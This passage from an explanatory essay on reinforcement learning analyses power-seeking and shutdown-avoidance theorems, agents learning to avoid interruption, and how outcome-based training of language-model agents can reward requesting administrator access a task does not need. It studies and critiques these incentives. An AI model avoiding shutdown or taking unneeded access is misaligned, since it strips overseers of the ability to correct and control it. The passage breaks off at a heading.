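| Q-learning | Forced action | 9 | Corridor |
| Sarsa | Forced action | 4.5 | Detour |
| Modified Sarsa, after training | Forced action | 9 | Corridor |
| Monte Carlo | Forced action | 4.5 | Detour |
| Q-learning | Change of state that ends reward | 4.5 | Detour |

The guarantee for a single agent also doesn't carry over to several agents learning together. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two self-driving cars on a narrow road. The driver in front sometimes brakes by hand, but not when the car behind is too close. The car behind can learn to follow closely, because that keeps the driver in front from braking and slowing both cars down. The proposed remedy is to remove the interrupted steps from the training data, which works only if the agents can detect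 each other's interruptions.

### Mixtures of the two methods

Most practical algorithms don't have to choose between one observed reward and a complete return. An n-step target uses n observed rewards and then an estimate:

Gₜ⁽ⁿ⁾ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹Rₜ₊ₙ + γⁿV(sₜ₊ₙ)

With n = 1, the n-step target is the ordinary temporal-difference target. If the n steps reach the end of the episode, the target contains no value estimate and equals the Monte Carlo return. At γ = 0.99, the value estimate has a weight of 0.99 in a one-step target and about 0.37 in a hundred-step target, so its errors matter less as n grows.

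The λ-return averages the targets of every length:

Gₜ(λ) = (1 − λ)[Gₜ⁽¹⁾ + λGₜ⁽²⁾ + λ²Gₜ⁽³⁾ + …]

Once a target reaches the end of the episode, all longer targets equal the complete return, so the complete return receives the remaining weight. λ has the same role in Schulman and colleagues' advantage estimates. In the two-episode example, λ = 0.5 gives S a value of 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.225, halfway between the values from the two methods.

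The choice between bootstrapping and full returns is usually about accuracy and speed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between bias and variance. A one-step target depends on only one random reward and transition, so it varies little, but it includes any error in the estimated value of the next state. A full return avoids this bias but varies more because it accumulates randomness over the whole episode.

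An algorithm with λ = 1 can still bootstrap at a time limit. If it adds a value estimate for the state at the cutoff, even its longest target contains that estimate, and the horizon can extend past the episode.

Longer targets also cause interruptions to lower the agent's value estimates again. A two-step Q-learning target for entering the corridor includes what happened after the operator forced the robot to stand still. Leike and colleagues restricted Rainbow to one-step targets for this reason. They report that with three-step targets, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky.

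## When do long horizons favour gaining power or avoiding shutdown?

Suppose an agent earns 0.1 on every step for as long as it stays active. Its overseers offer a one-off reward of 2 for accepting shutdown, after which it earns nothing. Staying active forever is worth 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 1 at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99. An agent that maximises its return therefore accepts the offer at γ = 0.9 and refuses it at γ = 0.99. The two options are worth the same at γ = 0.95.

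The same comparison applies to any optimal agent. According to *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), such an agent resists immediate shutdown whenever continuing has a strictly higher value. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) derives a similar threshold for a misaligned agent that could confront its overseers. The agent gains by confronting them only if γ exceeds some value between 0 and 1.

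The threshold depends on the rewards, though. If shutdown gave a reward of 11, the agent would accept it at both discount factors, and if it gave 0.5, the agent would refuse at both. Researchers have compared many reward functions, the rules that assign a reward to each state, in the same environment to find out whether long horizons generally favour staying active.

### Options and POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues developed the best-known theory of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021). One of their examples has eight states. From the starting state, the agent can enter a permanent shutdown state, a room on the left or a room on the right. Each room has an entrance, which the agent passes through once, and two inner states. In the left room, the agent can stay in L1 indefinitely but must leave L2 after one step. In the right room, it can stay in either R1 or R2. In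 both rooms, it can move back and forth between the inner states but can't return to the start.

They measure how much a state lets an agent achieve with a quantity called POWER:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function drawn at random, V\*(s, γ) is the highest return the agent could get from state s under R, and E is the average over draws of R. In this model the return from s includes R(s), the reward of s itself, which the definition subtracts because the agent is already in s and can't affect it. The remaining rewards have weights γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which add up to γ/(1 − γ). Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ therefore gives an average reward per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

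Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. An agent in the shutdown state gets the same reward forever, which is 1/2 on average. An agent in R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward, and the larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average. An agent in L1 does slightly worse, because if L2 has the higher reward, the agent can collect it only every other step.

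| State | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 | POWER at γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

A longer horizon increases the total reward at stake, but not the POWER of R1, because POWER is an average per step. On average, the best return from R1 exceeds the return from shutdown by (1/6) × γ/(1 − γ), which is 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. As in the opening example, a one-off reward has to be much larger to make up for shutdown when the horizon is long.

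POWER also depends on the distribution of reward functions being averaged. If the only possible reward function gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 elsewhere, the shutdown state has the most POWER. To claim that "most" reward functions favour having more options, Turner and colleagues therefore needed an argument that doesn't rely on one particular distribution.

### The symmetry argument

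A reward function that gives a reward of 1 in L1 and 0 everywhere else makes going left better than going right. If we swap the rewards of the two entrances, of L1 and R1, and of L2 and R2, the reward of 1 moves to R1 and going right becomes better. The swap has this effect on every reward function that favours left, because the agent can do in the right room everything it could do in the left one.

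Swapping the rooms doesn't always turn a reward function that favours going right into one that favours going left. If L2 and R2 each give a reward of 1 and all other states give 0, going right is better because the agent can stay in R2 but must keep leaving L2. Swapping the rooms leaves this reward function unchanged, so going right is still better.

Reward functions that favour left therefore can't outnumber those that favour right. Turner and colleagues describe this as a vote. For any reward function, each way of rearranging its rewards among the states counts as one vote for the direction it favours, and right always gets at least as many votes as left.

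"Most" here means only that at least as many arrangements favour one option as favour the other, so it does not guarantee a large majority. It also counts every arrangement equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some may be more likely than others in practice.

### How the result changes with the discount factor

At γ = 0, the agent moves to the neighbouring state with the highest reward. If all rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, shutdown and the two room entrances are equally likely to have the highest reward. Each is therefore optimal for a third of reward functions, however many options the rooms contain. Two thirds of reward functions still lead the agent away from shutdown, but only because two of the three neighbouring states are room entrances. A short horizon removes the preference for keeping options open but doesn't create a preference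 for shutdown.

For γ between 0 and 1, the symmetry argument applies if one side contains a step-for-step copy of everything the agent could do on the other. The right room contains such a copy of the left room's options, so going right is optimal at least as often as going left. Few real environments are this symmetrical.

At γ = 1, the theory requires less symmetry. The agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, so rewards it collects only on the way to its final state or cycle don't matter. Turner and colleagues prove that such agents tend to end up in the larger of two comparable sets of final states and cycles. Shutdown is only one final state, so some other final state or cycle usually gives a higher average reward. In the eight-state example with uniform random rewards, shutdown is optimal for about 24% of reward functions, going left for about 29% and going right for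 about 47%.

In one position in the video game Pac-Man, the agent dies if it goes left but can reach thousands of final states and cycles if it goes another way. Under most reward functions, an agent that maximises average reward avoids going left, even though few of those functions resemble the game's score.

The theorem for γ = 1 doesn't automatically hold for γ just below 1. In the eight-state example, suppose six states give a reward of 1 and the other two give 0. There are 28 ways to arrange these rewards. At any γ strictly between 0 and 1, seven arrangements make shutdown optimal but not going right, and six do the reverse. Shutdown comes out ahead because an agent that goes right loses one reward if the entrance to the right room gives 0. That single loss doesn't affect the long-run average, so when only the average counts, going right is favoured in seven arrangements and shutdown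 in one.

Turner and colleagues show that POWER changes continuously with γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER than another at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. But the action with more POWER isn't always optimal. In another of their examples, one direction leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3. With uniform random rewards, the direction with more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because it is a detour for the rest.

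*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* applies these theorems to a misaligned agent and concludes that for almost all reward functions the best strategy is to avoid or prevent shutdown. That conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. Even in the eight-state example at γ = 1, shutdown is optimal for nearly a quarter of the uniform random reward functions.

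### The same behaviour at a lower discount factor

With the rewards in the opening example, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 makes the agent accept shutdown. But knowing that γ is 0.9 isn't enough to predict this. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function R and discount factor γ, a different reward function R′ makes exactly the same policies optimal at another discount factor γ′. Both discount factors must lie strictly between 0 and 1. The new reward function is

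R′(s) = V\*(s, γ) − γ′ × max E[V\*(s′, γ)]

The maximum is over the available actions, and E averages over the states s′ that an action could lead to. The reward R′ is the state's original optimal value minus the value of the best next step, discounted by the new discount factor. With this reward, every state keeps its original value, so the agent ranks its actions in the same order.

In the opening example, where γ = 0.99, staying active has a value of 10 and accepting shutdown a value of 2. To keep the value of staying active at 10 when γ′ = 0.9, the reward for each active step must rise from 0.1 to 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. The agent then still refuses shutdown. The reward would have to be 5 at γ′ = 0.5 and 9.9 at γ′ = 0.01. The shorter the horizon, the more of the long-run value each step's reward has to contain.

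The formula can also make an agent with a long horizon accept shutdown. At γ = 0.9, the agent in the opening example prefers to accept. To keep that preference at γ′ = 0.99, the reward for each active step must be −0.08. Staying active forever is then worth −8, so the agent takes the reward of 2.

The effect of a discount factor on behaviour therefore depends on the reward function. Designers can remove an incentive to avoid shutdown by reducing γ while keeping the rewards fixed, but they may restore it if they then raise the rewards until the agent performs as well as before.

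### Goals that fit the training

Training doesn't pick reward functions at random, because designers choose the rewards the agent learns from. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, adapted the theory to account for this. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function that may differ from the one used in training. The agent's behaviour in the training states must be optimal for this learned reward function.

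Several goals can be consistent with the same training. In the video game CoinRun, the training levels always had a coin at the far end, so an agent could earn the same reward by aiming for the coin or for the end of the level. In test levels with the coin somewhere else, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Suppose the agent reaches an unfamiliar state in which it can either shut down or carry on. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of states it never visited, so rearranging those rewards gives another goal that fits the training just as well. For example, a goal that favours shutdown can be changed by swapping the reward of the shutdown state with that of a recurrent state, which the agent can return to again and again. With the opening example's rewards at γ = 0.9, the agent gets 2 once for shutting down or 0.1 per step in the recurrent state, which is worth 1 in total, so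 it shuts down. After the swap, it gets 0.1 once for shutting down or 2 per step in the recurrent state, which is worth 20, so it carries on.

The swap is certain to change the agent's choice if the agent's discounted number of visits to the recurrent state can exceed 1. If the agent needs ten steps to reach the state and can then stay there, this number is γ⁹/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.82. If the agent needs a hundred steps, γ must be above about 0.97. The argument therefore applies to more distant states as γ increases.

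For every goal that favours shutdown, there is a different goal that favours avoiding it for each qualifying recurrent state. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals compared favour avoiding shutdown. This minimum is half for one state, 90% for nine and 99% for ninety-nine.

Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions behind this result, some of which are strong. All rewards must be zero or positive. If each active step gave a reward of -0.1, a longer horizon would make shutdown more attractive. The agent must also be unable to get back from the new state to any state it saw in training, which is unusual for an agent that works in a familiar setting. Their shutdown state gives its reward once, whereas the one in the eight-state example gives its reward at every step. If shutdown kept giving 2 per step, a recurrent state would no longer have the advantage of giving reward repeatedly,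 and the proof wouldn't work.

The result also assumes that the agent learns a goal and that training is equally likely to produce each goal that fits. Neither assumption is certain. Training might favour simpler goals, for example, or goals close to the ones people describe in the training data. Krakovna and Kramar call for research on how likely their assumptions are to hold. Their model also uses a single γ, so we can infer little from the result about an agent that learns a goal with a much shorter horizon.

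### Does counting goals predict behaviour?

The theorems are part of a larger argument about instrumental convergence, the idea that a few intermediate aims, such as survival and resources, are useful for almost any final goal. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three increasingly strong claims that are often conflated in this argument: that power would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help most people with their goals, but few of them would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things.

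Thorstad argues that the theorems don't show that optimal agents would threaten humanity. They show that many reward functions favour keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, which is compatible with an agent that wants to stay active in order to help people. This seems right, since Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others when γ is close to 1, and write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers other agents. But shutdown avoidance can be a problem even in an agent that doesn't threaten humanity, because overseers may need to turn off any faulty agent.

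The philosopher Dmitri Gallow reaches a similar conclusion from a different starting point. In a draft titled *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow grants that an advanced AI's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, and asks whether any version of instrumental convergence is both true and strong enough to make catastrophe the default outcome. According to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Gallow finds only three convergent aims if one assumes little about the designers: preserving options, preserving current goals and leaving less of the future to chance. Gallow also argues that disempowering people might reduce an agent's options, for example by leaving it fewer others to interact with.

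Thorstad also argues that the number of options depends on how one describes the environment. The single shutdown state could be replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move around in but never leave. The theorems would then imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland, because it has so many options.

Suppose an agent with γ close to 1 can choose between shutdown and nine other final states, and the rewards of all ten are drawn independently from the same distribution. Shutdown is best for 10% of reward functions. If 91 Dreamland states replace the shutdown state, the best final state is a Dreamland state for 91% of reward functions.

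Thorstad argues that if the theorems do predict behaviour, designers can easily fix the problem by offering agents a Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would instead treat all the Dreamland states as much the same, then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do. The second possibility is more plausible, and it also weakens the case for shutdown avoidance, which relies on treating differences between the other final states as meaningful. A defender could reply that goals about the outside world really do depend on such differences, whereas few goals depend on which sheep an agent counts in Dreamland. But that reply uses information about which goals are likely, and the symmetry argument was meant to work without it.

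The most basic objection is that counting reward functions doesn't show which ones training will produce. Thorstad gives the example of a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values of the two outcomes gives a person who prefers robbery, but that doesn't mean the first person could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more arrangements that favour crime, without making crime much more likely. Similarly, designers choose rewards and training data to avoid certain goals, so the share of possible goals that favour avoiding shutdown could be very different from the share of trained agents that avoid it.

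Turner and colleagues partly accept this. They write that we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power under their conditions only when we have no other information. They also write that designers usually try to specify good rewards, though this may be hard.

A later theorem by Alexander Turner and Prasad Tadepalli answers a different objection, that real agents are rarely optimal. It covers any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning that changing its settings, such as the rewards, can redirect it from one set of actions to another. Suppose that whenever the procedure chooses shutdown, n rearrangements of its settings would each make it carry on, and that these rearrangements never produce the same settings twice. Then at least n times as many settings favour carrying on as favour shutdown. Krakovna and Kramar used this theorem to get their n/(n + 1).

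Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, argues that useful training processes are often retargetable, because developers want to be able to train the same system for many purposes. He also reports that the share of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. So the tendency doesn't depend on perfect optimisation. But this result is a count of settings, which developers don't choose at random. It extends the argument to more kinds of agents, but it doesn't answer the objection about which goals training produces.

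Krakovna and Kramar come closer to an answer, because they rule out every goal that conflicts with the agent's behaviour in training. The dispute is then about the remaining goals. Thorstad expects broad training to leave less room for bad goals, and notes that many examples of agents learning the wrong goal come from very simple systems. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

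That answer shows that the model recognises the plan as wrong, but it is weaker evidence of what a model trained on the final result would do midway through a long task. Turner makes a similar point about more advanced systems, which might know what people want without acting on it.

### What can be said without knowing an agent's goal?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the case for instrumental convergence with fewer assumptions about the environment. The agent makes choices in a decision tree where some branches depend on chance, and it cares only about the final outcome. Its goal is random, with no outcome more likely than another to be the one it wants and no goal ruled out in advance, but the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

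Suppose one option leaves open every prospect that another does, and some others as well, where a prospect is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to choose the first option. If that option lets the agent improve on the second's prospects whatever its goals, the agent is practically certain to choose it, even at a small risk of a bad outcome. Survival typically fits this pattern, because an agent that stays active can usually do nothing and get the same prospects as if it had been destroyed.

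Gallow objects that such results can be trivial, since some definitions of power guarantee that power is useful. Tarsney agrees that the proofs are elementary but argues that they still have consequences, such as the agent's willingness to take risks for power. The detour example showed that the definition of POWER does not guarantee that it is useful.

A more serious limit is that many choices can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One choice lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, with the other nine equally likely. An agent that likes every outcome except one prefers the first choice, which guarantees a good outcome, while the second gives it about a 92% chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second choice, which gives it a 25% chance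 of that outcome instead of about 11%. So which choice gives more power depends on what the agent wants. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of choices by power can avoid this problem.

The decision trees contain no discounting, so delay matters only if it changes the outcome. This corresponds to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 1 and a reward only at the end of each episode, which is how developers often train language models. With discounting, the time it takes to gain power also matters. In Hudson's grid world, for example, a detour to disable a shutdown tile was worth taking only up to a certain length.

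One agent can also have power without reducing anyone else's. Tarsney imagines a group of people ordering pizza who would each go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each person has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, as when an agent's goal requires it to keep running and its overseers want to turn it off.

Tarsney expects the theory to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most agents would want that power unless they already had very good prospects or getting it would require very large sacrifices. If future AI agents have to compete in a world where none can get close to such control, seeking power will often be risky and close off other options, and the theory may predict relatively little about their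 behaviour.

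## How does later reward reach earlier steps when language-model agents are trained?

A discount factor sets a horizon in steps, so a language model's horizon depends on what counts as a step. A step can be as small as a token, or it can be a turn, which is everything the model writes before its environment replies, such as reasoning followed by a search query. If each turn is a step and the task ends after one response, the episode is one step long.

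The effect of discounting depends heavily on whether it is applied per turn or per token. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) cites a software engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. With a discount factor of 0.99 per turn, a reward at the end of such a task keeps 53% of its weight at the first turn. With 0.99 per token, it keeps less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of its weight at the first token. A per-token discount factor would have to be about 0.999995 to keep the same 53%.

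### Training on single responses

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022), the model writes one response to a prompt, and a separate reward model trained on people's choices between responses scores it. The episode ends with the score, so nothing the user writes next can affect that score. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes single-response training as a bandit problem, which means one choice followed by one reward.

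Training on single responses is close to using a discount factor of 0 across turns. *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) calls such objectives myopic and notes that a model trained this way tries to resolve a request immediately and includes as much information as it can, whereas training on whole conversations can teach it to ask a question first. Single-response training isn't perfectly myopic, because people may prefer a response that they expect to lead to a useful result later in the conversation, and their score then reflects that expectation.

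Training on a final score isn't myopic across tokens, because the score is also used to train the earliest tokens. In reasoning models, those tokens can come long before the score. Zhang puts the average length of DeepSeek-R1's responses to problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics competition, at about 23,000 tokens.

PPO training often subtracts a penalty at each token for drifting from the original model. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) notes that PPO maximises the sum of rewards, so these penalties add up and may discourage long responses. Ending a response early avoids the remaining penalties. This incentive to stop early is a mild, unintended case of instrumental pressure.

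### A ten-turn task without a critic

Suppose an agent has ten turns to compile a sales report from a company database. The only reward comes after the last turn, when an automatic check gives 1 if the report is correct and 0 if it isn't. On turn 3, the agent can ask for administrator access. The job doesn't require this access, but having it lets the agent get around some awkward queries. With access, 60% of attempts pass, and without it 20% do. The agent asks in one attempt out of four, so 30% pass overall.

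GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task, gives an attempt with reward r this advantage:

A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If four attempts score 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token of an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the agent asked for access in the first attempt, each token of the request gets +1, the same as each token of the finished report.

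A single group is weak evidence about whether access helps. The fourth attempt passed without it, and its turn 3 also gets +1. Over many large groups, the group mean approaches 0.3, so before dividing by the standard deviation, an attempt with access gets +0.7 if it passes and −0.3 if it fails. Since 60% of attempts with access pass, they average 0.6 × 0.7 − 0.4 × 0.3 = +0.3, while attempts without access average −0.1. Training therefore makes the request for access more likely, although access itself earns no reward and GRPO uses no value estimates.

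GRPO also gives credit to turns that had no effect. Suppose that on turn 4, after getting access, the agent picks one of two equally good queries. Either query gets +0.3 on average, because the whole attempt does, so the agent doesn't learn to prefer one in the long run. But in any limited batch, one will get more credit by chance. Zhang describes the reverse problem in long tasks, where one wrong tool call on turn 3 causes dozens of correct later actions to get the same penalty.

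### The same task with a critic

Now add a critic that has learned the true chances of success. Its estimate is 0.3 before turn 3 and 0.6 once the agent has access. With γ = 1 and a one-step target, the credit for asking is

0 + 0.6 − 0.3 = +0.3

This equals the request's average credit under GRPO, but here the request gets the same credit in every attempt, including those that fail later. The query on turn 4 leaves the estimate at 0.6, so its credit is 0. If the estimate is still 0.6 before turn 10, the last turn, that turn gets +0.4 when the report passes and −0.6 when it doesn't. Bootstrapping therefore concentrates the pressure on the turn that raised the chance of success and removes most of the noise.

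A turn-level critic makes one estimate per turn, so all the tokens in the request share the +0.3. A token-level critic makes an estimate before each token, so it can place the credit on the words where the model asks for access. But it also has to carry credit across the tool outputs between turns, which the model didn't write. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* by linking the last token of one turn directly to the first token of the next.

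One-step credit depends on the accuracy of the critic's estimates. If the critic hasn't yet learned that access helps, and estimates 0.3 both before and after the request for access, the credit is 0. If it estimates 0.3 before the request but overestimates the benefit and gives 0.8 afterwards, the credit is +0.5. At λ = 1, with no bootstrapping, the credit is the final reward minus the estimate before the turn, so errors in later estimates don't affect it.

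### Training each turn separately

If training adjusts each turn only by that turn's own reward, everything the agent does before turn 10, including asking for access, gets a reward of 0 whether or not the report passes.

| Training | Access request, report passes | Access request, report fails | Access request, average | Query on turn 4 after access, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, before scaling | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
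| Critic, λ = 1 | +0.7 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Critic, one-step target | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.3 | 0 |
| Each turn separately | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Some methods calculate advantages separately for each response but still give earlier responses credit for later reward. One version of PPO in *VETTA*, an agent benchmark comparison by Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), does this by first copying the reward for the whole episode to the end of every response. An early response that requests access therefore gets credit for the report finished later.

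ArCHer, the method of Zhou and colleagues, runs two learning processes at once. In one, a critic learns the value of each whole turn by temporal-difference updates. The other trains the model on one turn at a time, as in single-response training, but replaces the reward model's score with the critic's estimate of the turn's advantage. For the request on turn 3, that estimate would be 0.3. Later reward influences the training on each turn because the critic's estimate already includes it.

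### Why critics fell out of use and partly came back

One reason to drop the critic was to save training resources. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives this reason when it introduces GRPO, and the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that a critic is typically as large as the model it helps to train.

The other reason was that critics worked badly on long reasoning. Guo and colleagues argue that the final reward is hard to predict from a partial response, especially when the model may later revise or contradict what it has written. They compared PPO and GRPO on mathematics problems with a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95, the usual default, but came close to it at λ = 1.

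*VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, explains why λ matters so much. At λ = 0.95, the temporal-difference error at the final reward has a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, in the credit of a token 100 steps earlier. The discount factor is 1, so the objective counts the final reward in full, but early tokens get almost all their credit from the critic's estimates rather than the observed reward. Those estimates start out biased if developers build the critic from a reward model, because it has learned to score finished responses and tends to score unfinished ones too low.

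The remedy in *VAPO* is to train the critic on Monte Carlo returns before the main training, then keep λ at 1 for the critic's targets. The policy can still use a lower λ. On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 60 with VAPO, 5 with ordinary PPO and about 50 with the best earlier method without a critic. VAPO also changed the loss function and the sampling, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to the critic.

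Developers training agents had another reason to return to critics, because GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, which wastes time when some attempts take far longer than others. Hou and colleagues therefore use one attempt per task and a token-level critic, and update the critic twice for each policy update. With the same clipping rule, their method scored 97.3% on the 2025 AIME and GRPO scored 93.5%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, their method scored 29.8% and GRPO scored 27.0%. When they replaced the critic with a running average of recent rewards for the same problem, the AIME score fell to 79.8%.

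Early training remains a weak point. Hou and colleagues found it essential to train the critic on a large amount of data beforehand, and the follow-up *Li²SAO* (2026) treats the errors of an uncalibrated critic as its main challenge.

The computation a critic requires may be less of an obstacle than it was. Chen and colleagues built a critic from only the first two of a language model's 28 layers. This cut the time spent on the critic by about 87% on one benchmark and 91% on another, and the resulting agents succeeded more often than those trained with the full-size critic.

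### Discount factors and λ in practice

Token-level training usually sets γ to 1. Yang and colleagues point out that a lower value would shrink the final reward more for longer responses and so favour short ones. Li and colleagues say that both γ and λ must be 1 in token-level PPO for agents, because even a tiny reduction makes early tokens "effectively invisible" and training diverges. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a reasoning system described in the survey *Reinforced MLLM* (2025), also used 1 for both.

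| Work | Step | γ | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Token | 1 | 1 |
| *VAPO* | Token | 1 | 1 for the critic, varies with length for the policy |
| Li and colleagues | Turn | 0.99 | 0.9 |
| Chen and colleagues, turn-level part | Turn | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Chen and colleagues, token-level part | Token | 1 | 1 |

The turn-level settings shorten the horizon. In a 64-turn task, γ = 0.95 would leave the final reward with about 4% of its weight at the first turn. But a smaller weight doesn't reverse the pressure in the sales report example. At γ = 0.95, the credit for asking for access falls from 0.30 to about 0.21, and it stays positive at any γ above 0 because asking carries no immediate penalty. In the comply-or-prepare example, by contrast, a low discount factor changed the agent's choice because complying gave a larger immediate reward.

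The varying λ in the table follows a formula from *VAPO*, λ = 1 − 1/(αl), where l is the length of the response in tokens and α is a constant. The *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that operates graphical interfaces, trained with α = 0.05. For a sequence of 10,000 tokens, λ is then 0.998, and the error at the last token enters the first token's credit with a weight of about two billionths. Hou and colleagues set α to 1.5, which gives a weight of about 0.51 for the same length. Early tokens in a UI-TARS-2 sequence this long therefore depend almost entirely on the critic for information about the final reward.

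### Do turn-level critics make better agents?

Zhou and colleagues report that ArCHer needed about a hundredth as much experience as methods such as PPO, in tests with models of up to 7 billion parameters. This is partly because ArCHer's critic learns from all earlier interactions, while PPO discards them. Bootstrapping from stored interactions also makes it possible to join separate episodes, as in the two-episode example. The critic estimates the value of the current policy, so it avoids the upward bias of Q-learning.

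Li and colleagues compared GRPO with token-level and turn-level PPO on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. On WebShop, a 3-billion-parameter model earned average rewards of 0.72 with GRPO, 0.73 with token-level PPO and 0.75 with turn-level PPO. On Sokoban, GRPO training collapsed, while a 7-billion-parameter model earned 2.90 with token-level PPO and 3.74 with turn-level PPO.

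They blame the collapse on GRPO's equal credit for all turns and its noisy advantages, but that can't be the whole explanation. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO collapsed, but so did VAPO, which has a critic, and a stricter limit on policy updates was enough to keep GRPO stable.

Chen and colleagues combined turn-level and token-level critics. The turn-level estimate sets the average credit for a turn, and the token-level estimate only redistributes credit among that turn's tokens. They tested this on two versions of Sokoban, one that rewards only solving the puzzle and one with more frequent rewards, and on ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks.

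| Training | Sokoban, sparse rewards | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 28.7% | 60.9% | 38.1% |
| GiGPO | 63.8% | 47.7% | 40.2% |
| PPO, token-level critic | 35.4% | 29.2% | 40.6% |
| PPO, turn-level critic | 78.1% | 78.7% | 50.7% |
| Combined critic | 84.9% | 80.7% | 52.2% |

The token-only critic did slightly better than GRPO in two of the three tests, but less than half as well as GRPO on Sokoban with frequent rewards. The critics that estimated values for whole turns beat GRPO by a wide margin in all three. The Sokoban figures average three rounds of testing one trained model, and the ScienceWorld figures come from a single round, so neither set shows how much the results would vary if the training were repeated. The combined critic's small lead over the turn-level one is therefore uncertain.

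GiGPO works without a critic by comparing actions that different attempts took from the same situation. With sparse rewards on Sokoban, it more than doubled GRPO's success rate. Training can thus assign credit to particular turns without learned value estimates, at least where situations repeat. *GEM* (2025) proposes another method without a critic, which gives each turn its own return, scaled across the whole batch. But with a single final reward and γ = 1, every turn of an attempt gets the same return, so credit is spread as evenly as in GRPO.

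Token-level values sometimes work better than turn-level ones. Hou and colleagues compared them on mathematics problems where the model could run Python code. After 400 training steps, the token-level critic reached 89.8% on the 2025 AIME, while the two turn-level versions reached 85.8% and 87.3%. This is probably because a turn in these problems can contain a long stretch of reasoning, with several good and bad decisions that a single number can't separate. In Sokoban, by contrast, each turn ends with a move, and the result depends on that move.

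These experiments measured task success but did not test whether more precise credit also makes agents take more access than they need. The sales report example suggests that more precise credit could teach this habit from fewer attempts.

### What developers disclose

The most detailed accounts come from developers that release their models openly. DeepSeek has published the GRPO formula and its reasons for dropping the critic. But Guo and colleagues write that DeepSeek-R1 had little large-scale reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluating those tasks takes too long, so DeepSeek's account mostly concerns single responses. ByteDance has published the algorithm and the λ formula for UI-TARS-2. Hou and colleagues, two of whom were interns at Z.AI, report that their method was part of the agent training of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, but they give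 settings only for experiments on a 30-billion-parameter model.

These accounts don't establish how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train their current agents. InstructGPT's use of PPO is public, but it dates from 2022 and concerns single responses. To judge the instrumental pressure on a newer agent, an outsider would need to know whether the result of a long task counts towards the reward for earlier turns, and with what discount. Knowing whether the developer uses a critic wouldn't answer either question.

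## Do language models trained on outcomes pursue instrumental goals more often?

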